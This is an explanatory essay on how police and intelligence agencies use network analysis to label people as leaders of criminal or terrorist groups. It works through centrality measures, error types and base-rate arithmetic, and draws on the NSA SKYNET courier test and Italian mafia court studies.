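# Ethical and legal risks of using network analysis to identify leaders of criminal and terrorist groups

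## How network analysis turns contacts into a claim about a person

Network analysis represents people as points and their contacts as links to find groups and the important positions inside them. Sociologists and anthropologists developed its basic methods by studying small social groups. Police forces and intelligence agencies now apply the same methods to phone records, arrests and sightings, and use the results to help decide who belongs to a criminal or terrorist group, who connects its parts and who runs it. A leader label is an official record or claim that a person directs such a group. Any part of the label that goes beyond the fact that people were in contact is an inference, yet the label can lead to surveillance, a place on a list, detention or prosecution.

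These tools are in demand partly because groups can be large and investigators are few. Sparrow (1991) observed in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence* that many agencies have far more leads than they can pursue. The Harris County Sheriff's Office in Texas reports in a presentation, *Beyond Shadows*, that its analysts handle tens of millions of data points, more than any officer can remember. In *Policing the Connected World*, a guide for the US Justice Department, Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo (2018) point out that an officer may know one beat deeply and the next hardly at all, and that relying on intuition without data lets bias in.

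Careful leaders pose a further problem because they stay away from the crimes. Someone who never handles the drugs or explosives leaves no evidence at the scene, but may still have to talk to the people who do. Sparrow's example was the Irish Republican Army, whose members worked in small, close teams. Their orders came through seldom-used channels outside the team, which Sparrow thought were the most valuable ones to monitor.

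There is also evidence that mapping contacts helps to concentrate effort. Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo report that 85 percent of gunshot victims in one high-crime part of Boston belonged to a single network of 763 people, roughly 5 percent of the residents. In New Haven, Connecticut, a map of feuds showed that only 21 of 52 street groups were in conflict with another. Police, residents and social services then held meetings with members of the most active groups, and monthly gang-involved shootings fell by 73 percent. The map was only one part of that programme, and it showed links between gangs rather than people. The result is a good argument for using network analysis to choose where to work, but whether the same methods can identify the person in charge is a separate and harder question.

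### From a record to a label

Almost any record that puts two people together can become a link. The National Public Safety Partnership's *PSP Guide to Social Network Analysis* (2018), which advises American police departments, lists field interviews, arrest reports, traffic stops, gang intelligence and ballistic matches. Sparrow adds sightings of two people together, phone bills and payments between accounts. Social media are another source. In 2017 the US National Institute of Justice convened a panel that looked at how police could use them, and Hollywood, Vermeer and colleagues (2018) reported its findings.

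Suppose a patrol officer stops a car with two men in it and writes both names on a field interview card. Before the card can be added to a network, a person or software has to decide who the two men are. In training slides, the National Public Safety Partnership warns that one man may appear in the files as Jonathon, Jon, Johnny, Jay Jay and Skinny Boy. Software may also fail to recognise "123 Olive Street" and "123 Olive St." as one place, according to Police Chief Magazine's *The Power of Social Network Analysis*. In *Using social network analysis to study crime*, Bright, Brewer and Morselli (2021) reviewed 72 studies that drew on criminal justice records and found deliberate errors, such as aliases and false information, as well as transcription errors.

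Once the names are matched, the stop becomes a row in a table with two columns, one name in each. Most of the meaning is lost at this step, because the row is the same whether the driver was giving a neighbour a lift, the two are brothers, or they were delivering heroin. A system can record the type of link and give it a weight, but Dempsey says in *Social Network Analytics in Policing and Security*, a primer for a British police ethics committee, that much police work treats a link as simply present or absent. Some systems even link people just because they live in the same block of flats, street or postcode.

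Software can then give each person a centrality score, which is any measure of how important their position in the network is. But Dempsey estimates that about 90 percent of the real and effective use of these networks consists of looking at the picture, without a score. Analysts may therefore label a person based more on what they see in the picture than on a formula, and a critique of the formulas will miss part of how people are labeled.

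If the police have already decided that a cluster of people is an organised gang, a traffic stop that links a car passenger to the cluster makes him a potential member, and the system may tag him as one. Dempsey calls the tag "new information" about him, although he has done nothing new. Dempsey also notes, fairly, that the police already held the data lawfully and that connecting what they hold is a necessary part of an investigation. But the next person to read the record sees "potential member" and not the traffic stop. Something similar happens in ordinary databases. During fieldwork for *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures*, an officer looked up a boy whose latest entry read "suspect of theft", called him a pickpocket, and read his other entries in that light.

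The tag may remain a lead that a detective checks and drops, or it may support surveillance, an entry on a gang list, an arrest or a charge. American law sets thresholds for some of these steps. Police need reasonable suspicion for a brief stop and probable cause, a higher level of evidence, for an arrest or a search warrant. Due process is a person's right to notice and a fair chance to answer before, or soon after, the state takes away liberty or another protected interest.

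### Central, broker, leader

Analysts rely mainly on two measures of centrality, degree and betweenness. A person's degree is the number of people they are directly linked to. Betweenness counts how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others.

In an example network of seven people, A, B and C all know each other, as do E, F and G. D knows only C and E.

| Person | Degree | Betweenness |
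|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 9 |
| E | 3 | 8 |
| F, G | 2 | 0 |

D's betweenness score is the number of pairs that can reach each other only through D. A, B and C each need D to reach E, F and G, which makes three times three, or 9 pairs. C connects A and B to D, E, F and G, which makes two times four, or 8 pairs, and E also scores 8 because E's position mirrors C's. D is therefore the most important person in the group by betweenness, despite being among the least important by degree. The result is also fragile, because if the police missed a single direct link between C and E, D's true betweenness would be zero instead of 9.

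D's score would be 9 whether D was a boss who speaks only to two lieutenants, a courier who carries parcels from one crew to the other, a lawyer with a client in each crew, or a cousin of both C and E who sees them at weddings.

Calling someone "central" means little without naming the measure, since C and E score highest on one and D on the other. D is a broker, a person who connects others who are not connected to each other, and brokers may or may not have authority. A leader is someone whom others obey, and a diagram of who has been in contact with whom contains no information about obedience. Better records can help a little. Sparrow thought that phone data showing who called whom, and how often, could give "crude clues" to a command structure. Even then, the caller may be passing on somebody else's orders. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014), a review of the research, cites a study of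 a mafia group in which wives relayed their husbands' instructions and so occupied nearly the same position in the network as their husbands.

Centrality can still be a useful clue. In ordinary social groups, powerful people often have many contacts or connect other people. Oliver found that researchers disagree about whether centrality indicates leadership in secret groups. Some hold that it is a good predictor, while others hold that the most central people are the most exposed, so a sensible leader will avoid being central.

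### What Sparrow proposed, and the doubts

Police analysts were still drawing networks largely by hand in 1991, when Malcolm Sparrow of Harvard's Kennedy School wrote about their methods. They usually used the Anacapa chart, which showed people as circles and relationships as lines, solid if confirmed and dotted if unconfirmed. To decide whom to put in the middle, the analyst counted each person's known associates, a measure called degree, and picked the person with the most. Sparrow saw that this was circular, because the answer depends on "who you know most about, rather than who is central or pivotal". An agency that watches one man closely will record more of his contacts, find him central, and watch him more closely.

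Sparrow proposed borrowing better measures from academic network analysis. He judged three of six kinds of centrality more useful to the police than degree: betweenness, the number of fragments a network breaks into when a person is removed, and a measure of how much traffic passes through a person. He added that the best target is also hard to replace. If two people have exactly the same contacts, arresting one achieves little, because the other can take over.

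Sparrow's aim was to find a criminal organisation's weak points. On this reasoning, a courier whom nobody can replace is an excellent target, even if the courier is not in charge. Much of the later confusion between brokers and leaders comes from assuming that the person whose removal would do the most damage is also the person who gives the orders.

Sparrow acknowledged that criminal records are always incomplete and that the gaps are not random, because they reflect investigators' assumptions about where to look. A network's boundaries are also unclear, since crime families intermarry and some figures matter precisely because they deal with several groups. With no obvious rule for whom to leave out, measures that depend on the shape of the whole network become close to arbitrary. Gerdes, in *Illuminating Dark Networks*, traces the difficulty to the origins of the standard tools, which researchers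 built to study companies and groups of friends. Researchers know who belongs to such groups and can ask the members about each other, but they cannot survey a terrorist cell.

The choice of police records can change who appears central to a group. *The Complexity of Crime Network Data* (Rostami and Mondani, 2015) compared three sources on the same 31 current and former members of a Stockholm street gang: intelligence assessments, a surveillance register and co-offending records, which link people suspected of the same crime. The 2010 assessment placed a man called M2 in the top tier. He had no links in the surveillance register but ranked first on both degree and betweenness in the co-offending records. Another member, M22, was joint second on degree in the surveillance register but had no co-offending links. Across the gang, the correlation between degree scores in the surveillance and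 co-offending records was only 0.27.

One detail from the same gang counts in favour of network analysis. In their 2007 assessment, the police assumed that the gang's founder and president controlled it. He had only two links in the co-offending records up to that year, and the other members later expelled him. Rostami and Mondani suggest that his marginal position may help to explain his fall. The network data may therefore have revealed something that the investigators missed. But the investigators were right that he held the title at the time, and a network score alone could not have shown which fact mattered more. Co-offending records are also flawed because they count suspects, some of whom are innocent.

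Even with better records, a person's number of contacts, or degree, may not show how much power they have. In *Covert network analysis*, a chapter in a book edited by Gerdes, Bienenstock and Salwen question the assumption that network measures "carry the same meaning regardless of context or scale". They accept that power and degree often go together, but call it a fallacy to infer power from degree, since mailroom staff and people who deliver pizza have many contacts and very little power. Their cautionary case is Abu Zubaydah, whom President George W. Bush described in 2002 as al-Qaeda's chief of operations and whom the journalist Ron Suskind later described as a minor figure who booked travel. They say nobody knows whether network data played any part in the judgment that he was chief of operations, but that it easily could have, because a travel agent's phone records would look important.

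They ask analysts to return to research on exchange networks, in which people bargain with each other and a deal with one partner may rule out a deal with another. Imagine five dealers in a row, P, Q, R, S and T, who can each trade only with a neighbour and only once a day. R, in the middle, has the highest betweenness (4, against 3 for Q and S) but a weak bargaining position. P can trade only with Q, and T only with S, so P and T will accept poor terms, and R has to match those terms to get any business. If the same links carried gossip, which a person can pass on to any number of others, R would be well placed to hear it and to hold it back. The diagram and the scores are the same in both cases, so an analyst has to know what flows along the links before interpreting a score. Oliver found that studies of covert groups often mix several kinds of tie or don't specify which kind they used.

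### Three kinds of false attribution

A wrong label, or false attribution, can come from an identity error, a link error or a role error.

An identity error occurs when the person the police have labelled is linked to someone else's records. For example, software may merge the records of two men who share a name and a birth year, so that the labelled man appears to have all of the other man's contacts.

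A link error means that a recorded contact did not happen, or did not mean what the analyst thought it meant. Dempsey gives two examples from commercial fraud detection. A large American insurer's system flagged military bases as suspicious because soldiers filing claims from a base shared an internet address. A system for a client in Turkey produced enormous networks of people whose only connection was some version of the name Mohammed. In both cases, the engineers noticed the fault because the results were absurd, and could fix it by excluding the address or the name. A false link between two young men from the same housing estate would be harder to notice because it looks plausible.

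In a role error, the person and the contacts are real, but the person is not a leader, or not a member at all. An analyst could easily make this error about D, the cousin. Relatives are a common case, and Oliver notes that network graphs of terrorist groups often include family members who are not terrorists.

Each type of error needs its own check. A date of birth or a fingerprint can expose a mistaken identity, and checking the officer's original card can expose a bad link. Neither check helps the lawyer in the seven-person example, who was correctly identified and did make the calls. Collecting more calls would only make the lawyer look more central. To correct a role error, investigators need evidence about what was said or done.

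### Starting from a suspect or from a pattern

In a suspect-based search, investigators start with a known person and identify that person's contacts. In a pattern-based search, they start with a description of suspicious behaviour and search a whole population for people who fit it.

The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 uses this distinction to decide which searches U.S. agencies must report to Congress. They must report on pattern-based searches for signs of terrorism or crime, but not on searches that use a specific individual's name or other identifiers. The privacy advocacy group EPIC (2025) accepts that reporting every search on a suspect would be a heavy burden and would expose live investigations, but argues that a blanket exemption leaves too much unseen. Agencies have also blurred the distinction. In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that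 DataSphere, a tool for finding unknown terrorist relationships, was exempt partly because its database held only terrorism information. EPIC agrees that DataSphere was exempt, since its searches began from known people, but objects to that reasoning because the exemption depends on how a search begins, and almost any database contains names.

A suspect-based search also becomes harder to distinguish from a pattern-based one as it spreads. If everyone has 100 contacts, a suspect-based search takes in 100 people at the first step, up to 10,000 at the second and up to a million at the third, but the original suspicion applies to only one person. Dempsey advises caution about anyone beyond the first step and would ask for additional evidence before treating such a person as an associate. Software can also rank every cluster in a database by its shape without starting from a suspect. This is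 a pattern-based search, even if the screen shows the same circles and lines.

A suspect-based search begins with a reason to look at somebody. In a pattern-based search, the pattern has to supply that reason, so the search depends on how well the pattern separates terrorists or gang leaders from other people. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that data mining had helped companies spot consumer fraud but was less helpful against terrorism, because little is known about which patterns indicate it. The tools have changed a great deal since then. EPIC describes systems that interpret patterns as well as find them, and that process text, images and video. Software that reads messages has some chance of telling whether D is the lawyer or the boss, which a count of contacts could not do. Such software also makes it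 practical to search far more people whom nobody previously suspected.

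## Probability: why a low error rate can still flag mostly innocent people

A pattern-based search can be wrong about very few of the people it covers and still produce a list made up mostly of innocent people. Three numbers determine how good the list is. The base rate is the share of the people searched who really are targets. Recall is the share of those targets whom the tool finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it flags anyway. Together they give the precision, which is the share of flagged people who really are targets:

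precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The probability that a flagged person is a target is the number of targets flagged divided by the total number of people flagged. When targets are rare, even a small percentage of non-targets can outnumber all the targets.

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, use a medical example. A test detects 99 percent of cases of a disease and wrongly reports the disease in 1 percent of healthy people. If 300 million people take it and one in a thousand is ill, the test finds 297,000 of the 300,000 patients, but it also sends almost 3 million healthy people for a biopsy. Only 9 percent of those who test positive are ill, so a 1 percent false-positive rate does not mean that a positive result is 99 percent reliable.

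As a rule of thumb, most flagged people are targets only if the false-positive rate is lower than recall multiplied by the base rate.

### The search for couriers in Pakistan

In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested software for finding couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of NSA slides later leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden, describes the test. The analysts searched about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, that had appeared in Pakistan. They looked for phones that behaved like couriers' phones, rather than following calls outward from a suspect ("without using any call chaining techniques from known selectors"). This was a pattern-based search, although the pattern came from known couriers.

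The software used 80 measurements of how each phone moved and communicated. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, also described a related presentation that listed behaviours of interest, including travelling from Peshawar to Lahore and back, changing SIM cards often, taking overnight trips, and only receiving calls.

The NSA had only seven known courier phones to learn from. The analysts set one aside, trained the software to distinguish the other six from ordinary phones, and checked how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

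The analysts' first method averaged the couriers' behaviour and looked for phones close to the average. To catch half of the couriers, it had to flag 20 percent of everyone else, or 11 million phones in the full population. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees built from random parts of the data, caught the same share of couriers with a false-positive rate of 0.18 percent. The analysts then added training examples by collecting phone numbers from NSA reports that contained the word "courier" and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008 percent, or eight phones in the sample of 100,000.

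Across 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18 percent would wrongly flag about 99,000, and a rate of 0.008 percent about 4,400. The share of flagged people who are couriers depends on how many couriers there really were, and the slides contain no estimate of that number. The table assumes that each person has one phone and that the software finds half of the couriers.

| Real couriers | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
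|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

With 1,000 couriers, nine of every ten phones the better version flagged would therefore not belong to couriers. For half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009 percent, a ninth of the rate the NSA reported.

The NSA also used the software to rank all 55 million phones. Of the 500 highest scorers, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas a random selection would have included fewer than one on average. Six of the top 100 were under surveillance, which the analysts described as a 46-fold improvement over chance. These results count in the method's favour, but being under surveillance does not prove that someone is a courier, and the slides include no follow-up of the other 479. The number in the top 500 was only 5 until the analysts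 added phone numbers from the agency's own reports. Some of those phones were probably under surveillance already, and the slides contain no mention of removing them before the count.

### How far to trust the error rates

The best-known criticism of the test appeared in Grothoff and Porup's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), published on the technology site Ars Technica. Their main expert, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were too few known terrorists to train or test the software. Even if the seven known couriers were a random sample, a threshold that catches half of them could catch between about a fifth and four-fifths of couriers in general.

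Grothoff and Porup point out that the seven couriers came from a known cluster, while the 100,000 other people were picked at random. Studying six members of a group should make the seventh easier to recognise than a courier who works for someone else. Ball added that the software would miss terrorists who did not resemble the ones in its training data.

Ball said the NSA's assessment was "completely bullshit" if the agency had tested the software on the records it had used for training. It had not done so for the couriers, since the analysts held out each one in turn. The slides do not make clear whether they also held out the 100,000 ordinary phones. If they did not, the software had already learned to treat those phones as innocent, and its false-positive rate on the rest of Pakistan would be higher than 0.18 or 0.008 percent. SC Magazine later reported a milder version of Ball's view,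 that random forests are a good method but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

Grothoff and Porup erred in the opposite direction by applying the 0.008 percent rate to Pakistan's whole population, which gave 15,000 people, although the NSA searched 55 million phones. The test may also have slightly overstated the false-positive rate, because any real courier flagged among the 100,000 random phones would have counted as a false alarm. If the country had 1,000 couriers, the sample would have contained about two.

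### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and adds that he works for Al Jazeera. Grothoff and Porup call him the highest-rated target overall, but the slide ranks the phone first only among those that had made those journeys.

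Zaidan's score is explained by his work as a journalist, which included reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda, interviewing Osama bin Laden several times, and receiving bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast. The Intercept concluded that his movements and calls resembled those of known couriers. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. Peter Bergen, who had also interviewed bin Laden, called him a first-class journalist and said that the same standard would make any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda a suspect. Files from bin Laden's compound indicate that al-Qaeda members saw Zaidan as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned that treating such reporting as evidence of terrorism could deter other journalists.

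The slide gives Zaidan, a journalist, a number from the government's terrorism database, so, as The Intercept noted, officials had apparently labelled him a terrorist suspect before SKYNET scored him. The NSA declined to explain the label, and the slides contain no evidence for it. If the label, like the high score, was based on his contacts with militants, the score did not independently confirm it.

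The software looked for people who moved and called like couriers, and Zaidan did, so his score may not have been a mistake. The unsupported step was to infer from this behaviour that he belonged to al-Qaeda, which makes this a possible role error. A lower false-positive rate would not have fixed it, because a reporter and a courier can leave the same trail in phone records.

Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, appointed Zaidan media adviser in August 2025, and Zaidan still held the post a year later, according to Eyon (2026), in *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch*. Jordan Daily reported that analysts saw the appointment as a possible rapprochement with the Muslim Brotherhood, or at least with one of its former figures. This might be relevant to the slide's second label, which Zaidan had denied, but it is not evidence that he belonged to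 al-Qaeda.

### From a flag to a strike

No public evidence shows that a SKYNET flag alone led to a strike, although Grothoff and Porup's title suggests that the software's errors killed people. They concede that they do not know what happened to people after the software flagged them. There is still some reason to worry, because Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reported that officials often identified drone targets partly from phone data.

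Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed both outlets' accounts. The slides describe preliminary results, which supports some scepticism. A courier is also often more useful alive because he can lead investigators to someone more important, as one led the CIA to bin Laden. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* says the agency may since have refined or abandoned the method.

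The formula cannot settle this because it doesn't cover what happens after a phone is flagged. A list of 4,900 phones, 500 of which belong to couriers, is a good place to start if an analyst will then read a file, but missile strikes on everyone listed would kill about nine innocent people for every courier. Arithmetic also cannot show whether an analyst who reads the file would notice the mistake. Finding that out requires experiments with human reviewers.

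### Can pattern searches work for rare crimes?

Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued against this kind of search six years before the NSA's test. Models of card fraud draw on thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is different, so Jonas and Harper concluded that there is no reliable pattern to learn. Looking for anything unusual would work no better, since innocent people do unusual things and terrorists can try to act normally.

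Their example was Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Asher searched American records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list of the 1,200 biggest threats contained five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99 percent of those listed were not hijackers, even though Asher compiled the list after the attacks.

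The same result can also look very successful. Nineteen hijackers among 300 million people is about one in 16 million, while five in 1,200 is one in 240, a roughly 66,000-fold improvement that data miners call lift. Asher's lift is not a fair measure of what he could have done beforehand, because he already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated. But the two sides can disagree about the same list because, when the base rate is tiny, a list can have both high lift and very low precision.

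In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to the US Senate, Kim Taipale (2007), who ran a technology policy centre, replied that any appreciable lift helps an agency decide where to send scarce investigators. Attacks are rare, but preparations such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases are more common, so software can learn to recognise them. Taipale accepted that a single pass over a whole population would flag mostly innocent people, but said that real systems work in stages, and only the people flagged at one stage go on to the next.

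The argument is quite strong when applied to SKYNET. The better version would flag 500 couriers and 4,400 other people. If a second test flagged 90 percent of those couriers and 1 percent of the others, 450 couriers and 44 innocent people would remain, and precision would rise from 10 to 91 percent.

Staged screening works well only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on travel and contact with militants, both will tend to flag people like Zaidan. If the second test wrongly flags half of the 4,400 instead of 1 percent, precision reaches only 17 percent. Taipale cited research on model systems to support staged screening but acknowledged that real systems needed more study. He wanted agencies to use the results only to guide investigations, never as proof of guilt.

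### Starting from a suspect

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to analyse links starting from suspects. In August 2001 the FBI began looking for Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two future hijackers whom the CIA had already connected to al-Qaeda. It assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, as a routine lead with a 30-day deadline. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book. Various hijackers shared homes, addresses, phone numbers and payment cards, so finding those two might have led to others. Jonas and Harper admit that this argument relies on hindsight, but it does not require a new way of predicting who is a terrorist.

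Starting from a suspect raises the base rate in the formula. Suppose there are 1,000 couriers among 55 million people, everyone again has 100 contacts, and five of each courier's contacts are also couriers. The search starts from one real courier and applies the SKYNET software to everyone it reaches. For simplicity, the table ignores overlapping contacts and any couriers reached through ordinary people.

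| People searched | Number | Couriers | Base rate | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts | 100 | 5 | 5% | 94% | 99.7% |
| Second step | 10,000 | 25 | 0.25% | 41% | 94% |
| Third step | 1 million | 125 | 0.0125% | 3% | 44% |
| Everyone | 55 million | 1,000 | 0.0018% | 0.5% | 10% |

Each step multiplies the number of people by 100 but the number of couriers by only five, so the base rate falls by a factor of 20. George Danezis, a computer security researcher at University College London, made a similar point to Grothoff and Porup. The same software would wrongly flag fewer people if the NSA applied it only within two steps of people of interest, but in the test on the slides, the agency applied it to everyone.

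If an agency treats every contact as a suspect without using a second source of evidence, its precision equals the base rate. In this example, it would be wrong about 95 of 100 people at the first step and 399 of every 400 at the second.

Even the better figures in the table are probably too optimistic. They use the same false-positive rate for people close to a courier as for everyone else, but a courier's relatives and neighbours may travel the same roads, visit the same towns and call the same people as the courier. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, precision would fall to 34 percent at the first step and 2 percent at the second. The expected base rate at each of the first two steps is also roughly half as high if there is only an even chance that the first suspect is a courier.

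Jonas and Harper's preference for starting with suspects is well justified for direct contacts but much less so for more distant ones. By the third step from a suspect, the numbers support Taipale's view that suspect-based and pattern-based searches are two ends of a spectrum.

Little public data exists on how real leads turned out. In written answers after the hearing at which Taipale testified, Harper (2007) said secrecy made it difficult to tell which government programmes used data mining or whether it worked. One exception is Stellarwind, a secret NSA surveillance programme that sent tips to the FBI after the 2001 attacks. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that FBI lawyers examined a sample of the tips from 2001 to 2004 and found that 1.2 percent had made a "significant contribution". A later review of leads from the wiretapping part of the programme, covering August 2004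 to January 2006, found none that had helped the bureau's counterterrorism work. Gant News reported that FBI officials and other intelligence agencies still called the programme useful.

The lawyers counted a tip as a success if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or develop a confidential informant. The 1.2 percent could therefore exclude tips about real terrorists whom the FBI already knew and include tips about innocent people who became informants, so it does not measure precision.

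## Tests against court records: how often central people were really the leaders

To measure how often network analysis identifies leaders correctly, researchers need a list of the real leaders that does not depend on network scores. Italian mafia cases can provide one. Belonging to a mafia is a crime in Italy, so prosecutors have to prove how a group is organised, and the court files often record both who met whom and who held which office. Francesco Calderoni, of the Università Cattolica in Milan, has used such files in several studies.

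### Operation Infinito

The most favourable results come from Operation Infinito, an investigation of the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia from Calabria in southern Italy that had set up groups around Milan. Police arrested more than 160 people in July 2010. The 'Ndrangheta suits this kind of test because each local group has a boss and other formal officers, such as an accountant and someone in charge of violence. In conversations that police recorded, the suspects often discussed who held these posts, especially after the 2008 murder of the man who coordinated the groups in Lombardy. Calderoni (2015), in *Predicting Organized Crime Leaders*, identified the leaders mainly from this evidence and did not count anyone as a leader for attending a particular meeting.

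Calderoni built the network from a detention order of more than 700 pages, linking people who had attended the same meeting. Meetings of two or three people often took place in cars that the police had bugged, so Calderoni excluded small meetings to avoid overrepresenting the most closely watched suspects. That left 129 meetings attended by 215 people, of whom 33 held a leading office, 135 were ordinary members, 43 had an unknown affiliation and only four were known outsiders.

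Calderoni then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that converts measurements of a person into a probability, in this case the probability of being a leader. An automatic procedure chose two measures from a longer list: betweenness and valued degree. Valued degree counts a link once for every shared meeting, so two people who met five times add five to each other's score. The formula is:

log-odds of being a leader = −4.261 + 0.036 × valued degree + 0.942 × betweenness

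The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being a leader to the probability of not being one, and betweenness is a percentage of the highest possible score. Someone with average scores (31.1 for valued degree and 0.7 for betweenness) has about an 8 percent probability of being a leader. If valued degree stayed the same, betweenness would have to reach 3.3, almost five times the average, to raise the probability to 50 percent, the usual threshold for calling someone a leader.

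The model classified 92.6 percent of the people correctly, which is less impressive than it sounds. Because only 33 of the 215 were leaders, calling nobody a leader would have been right 84.7 percent of the time. Calderoni also gives separate success rates for leaders (66.7 percent) and for everyone else (97.3 percent), which correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Model said leader | Model said not a leader | Total |
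|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Others | 5 | 177 | 182 |
| Total | 27 | 188 | 215 |

The model classified 27 people as leaders, and 22 of them were, a precision of 81 percent. Picking names at random would have given a precision of 15 percent. The model missed a third of the actual leaders.

Calderoni repeated the analysis using only the meetings held up to each of four successive dates, to test whether the method could help during an investigation.

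| Meetings up to | Number of meetings | Leaders found | Others wrongly flagged | Precision | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of calling nobody a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 34 | 12 of 27 | 5 of 55 | 71% | 75.6% | 67.1% |
| December 2008 | 53 | 17 of 31 | 5 of 95 | 77% | 84.9% | 75.4% |
| June 2009 | 93 | 19 of 33 | 3 of 150 | 86% | 90.7% | 82.0% |
| February 2010 | 118 | 21 of 33 | 4 of 172 | 84% | 92.2% | 83.9% |

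In June 2008, detectives could not have used these regression models to find 12 of the 27 leaders from 34 meetings, although that result would have been very useful. A regression sets its weights by comparing leaders with everyone else, so Calderoni had to supply the names of all 27 in advance. The models also used information about who faced a mafia charge, which comes from the detention order at the end of the case.

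The 92.6 percent figure has a similar weakness. Calderoni tested the formula on the same 215 people whose data had set its weights, which usually makes a formula look more accurate than it would be on new people.

### The same method in four investigations

Calderoni and Superchi (2019), in *The Nature of Organized Crime Leadership*, extended the work to four 'Ndrangheta investigations, including Infinito. They compared meetings with wiretapped phone calls and used a stricter definition of a leader, which in most of the cases covered only bosses and deputy bosses. Sixteen of the 70 leaders, or 23 percent, never appeared in the wiretap networks. In Operation Crimine, the investigation in Calabria itself, half were missing.

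For each network, Calderoni and Superchi tried six combinations of measures. The table gives the best result from each.

| Investigation | Leaders | Found from meetings | Found from wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aemilia | 6 | 3 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Crimine | 24 | 6 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Infinito | 25 | 11 (44%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Minotauro | 15 | 5 (33%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |

The wiretap percentages exclude the leaders who never appeared in the calls. If those leaders are included, the wiretap model for Crimine identified one leader in 24.

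In Infinito, the wiretap model did only slightly better than chance. It found four leaders, while picking 23 of the 163 people at random would find about three on average. This comparison may be a little unfair to the model, which might have named far fewer than 23 people. Calderoni and Superchi acknowledge that their models wrongly flagged some people but do not say how many, so their results show recall but not precision.

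Some of the success with meetings had little to do with network position. One of the six combinations used only the number of meetings a person had attended and whether that person faced a mafia charge, which reflected the prosecutors' own suspicions. It found 19 of the 70 leaders, and in Infinito it equalled the best model. Betweenness alone found 18. A model that added all the network measures to attendance and charges found 24, a modest improvement.

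The share of leaders found also depends on how a leader is defined. In Infinito, it fell from two-thirds in the 2015 study to 44 percent under the stricter definition. When Calderoni and Superchi added accountants and certain other officers, their best model identified 20 of 34. High betweenness seems to identify a layer of office-holders better than it identifies the boss. The researchers also reclassified a few leaders as non-leaders because they were in prison, had died early in the investigation or belonged to groups elsewhere. This makes sense in a study of active leaders, but an agency using the method would not know whom to leave out.

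Calderoni and Superchi think meetings identify leaders better than phone calls do, because a boss can stay off the phone but cannot skip important meetings without losing standing. In October 2009, police filmed 23 men having dinner at a social club for the elderly near Milan, where the heads of the local groups approved a new coordinator for Lombardy. Weddings and funerals serve a similar purpose. A group without formal positions and ceremonies may not expose its leaders this way, and Calderoni notes that international drug trafficking may rely more on phones than on meetings.

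### A claim of more than 90 percent precision

Brunetto, Calderoni and Piccardi (2016), in *Communities in criminal networks*, returned to Infinito using community detection, which divides a network into clusters of people who mostly meet each other. They measured how strongly each person was linked to their own cluster and how evenly their contacts were spread across all the clusters, then multiplied the two, so that people with high scores were both important in their own cluster and well connected elsewhere.

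The abstract reports "above 90% precision" in classifying people as bosses or non-bosses, but this figure is overall accuracy, the share of all 254 people classified correctly. Only 34 of them were bosses, so labeling everyone a non-boss would have been 86.6 percent accurate. The best model that used the combined cluster score was 92.9 percent accurate. It found 20 of the 34 bosses and wrongly flagged four other people, so its precision, the share of flagged people who were bosses, was 83 percent. The older method, using only betweenness and valued degree, did slightly better. It found 21 bosses and wrongly flagged two people, for a precision of 91 percent, which does fit the abstract's wording.

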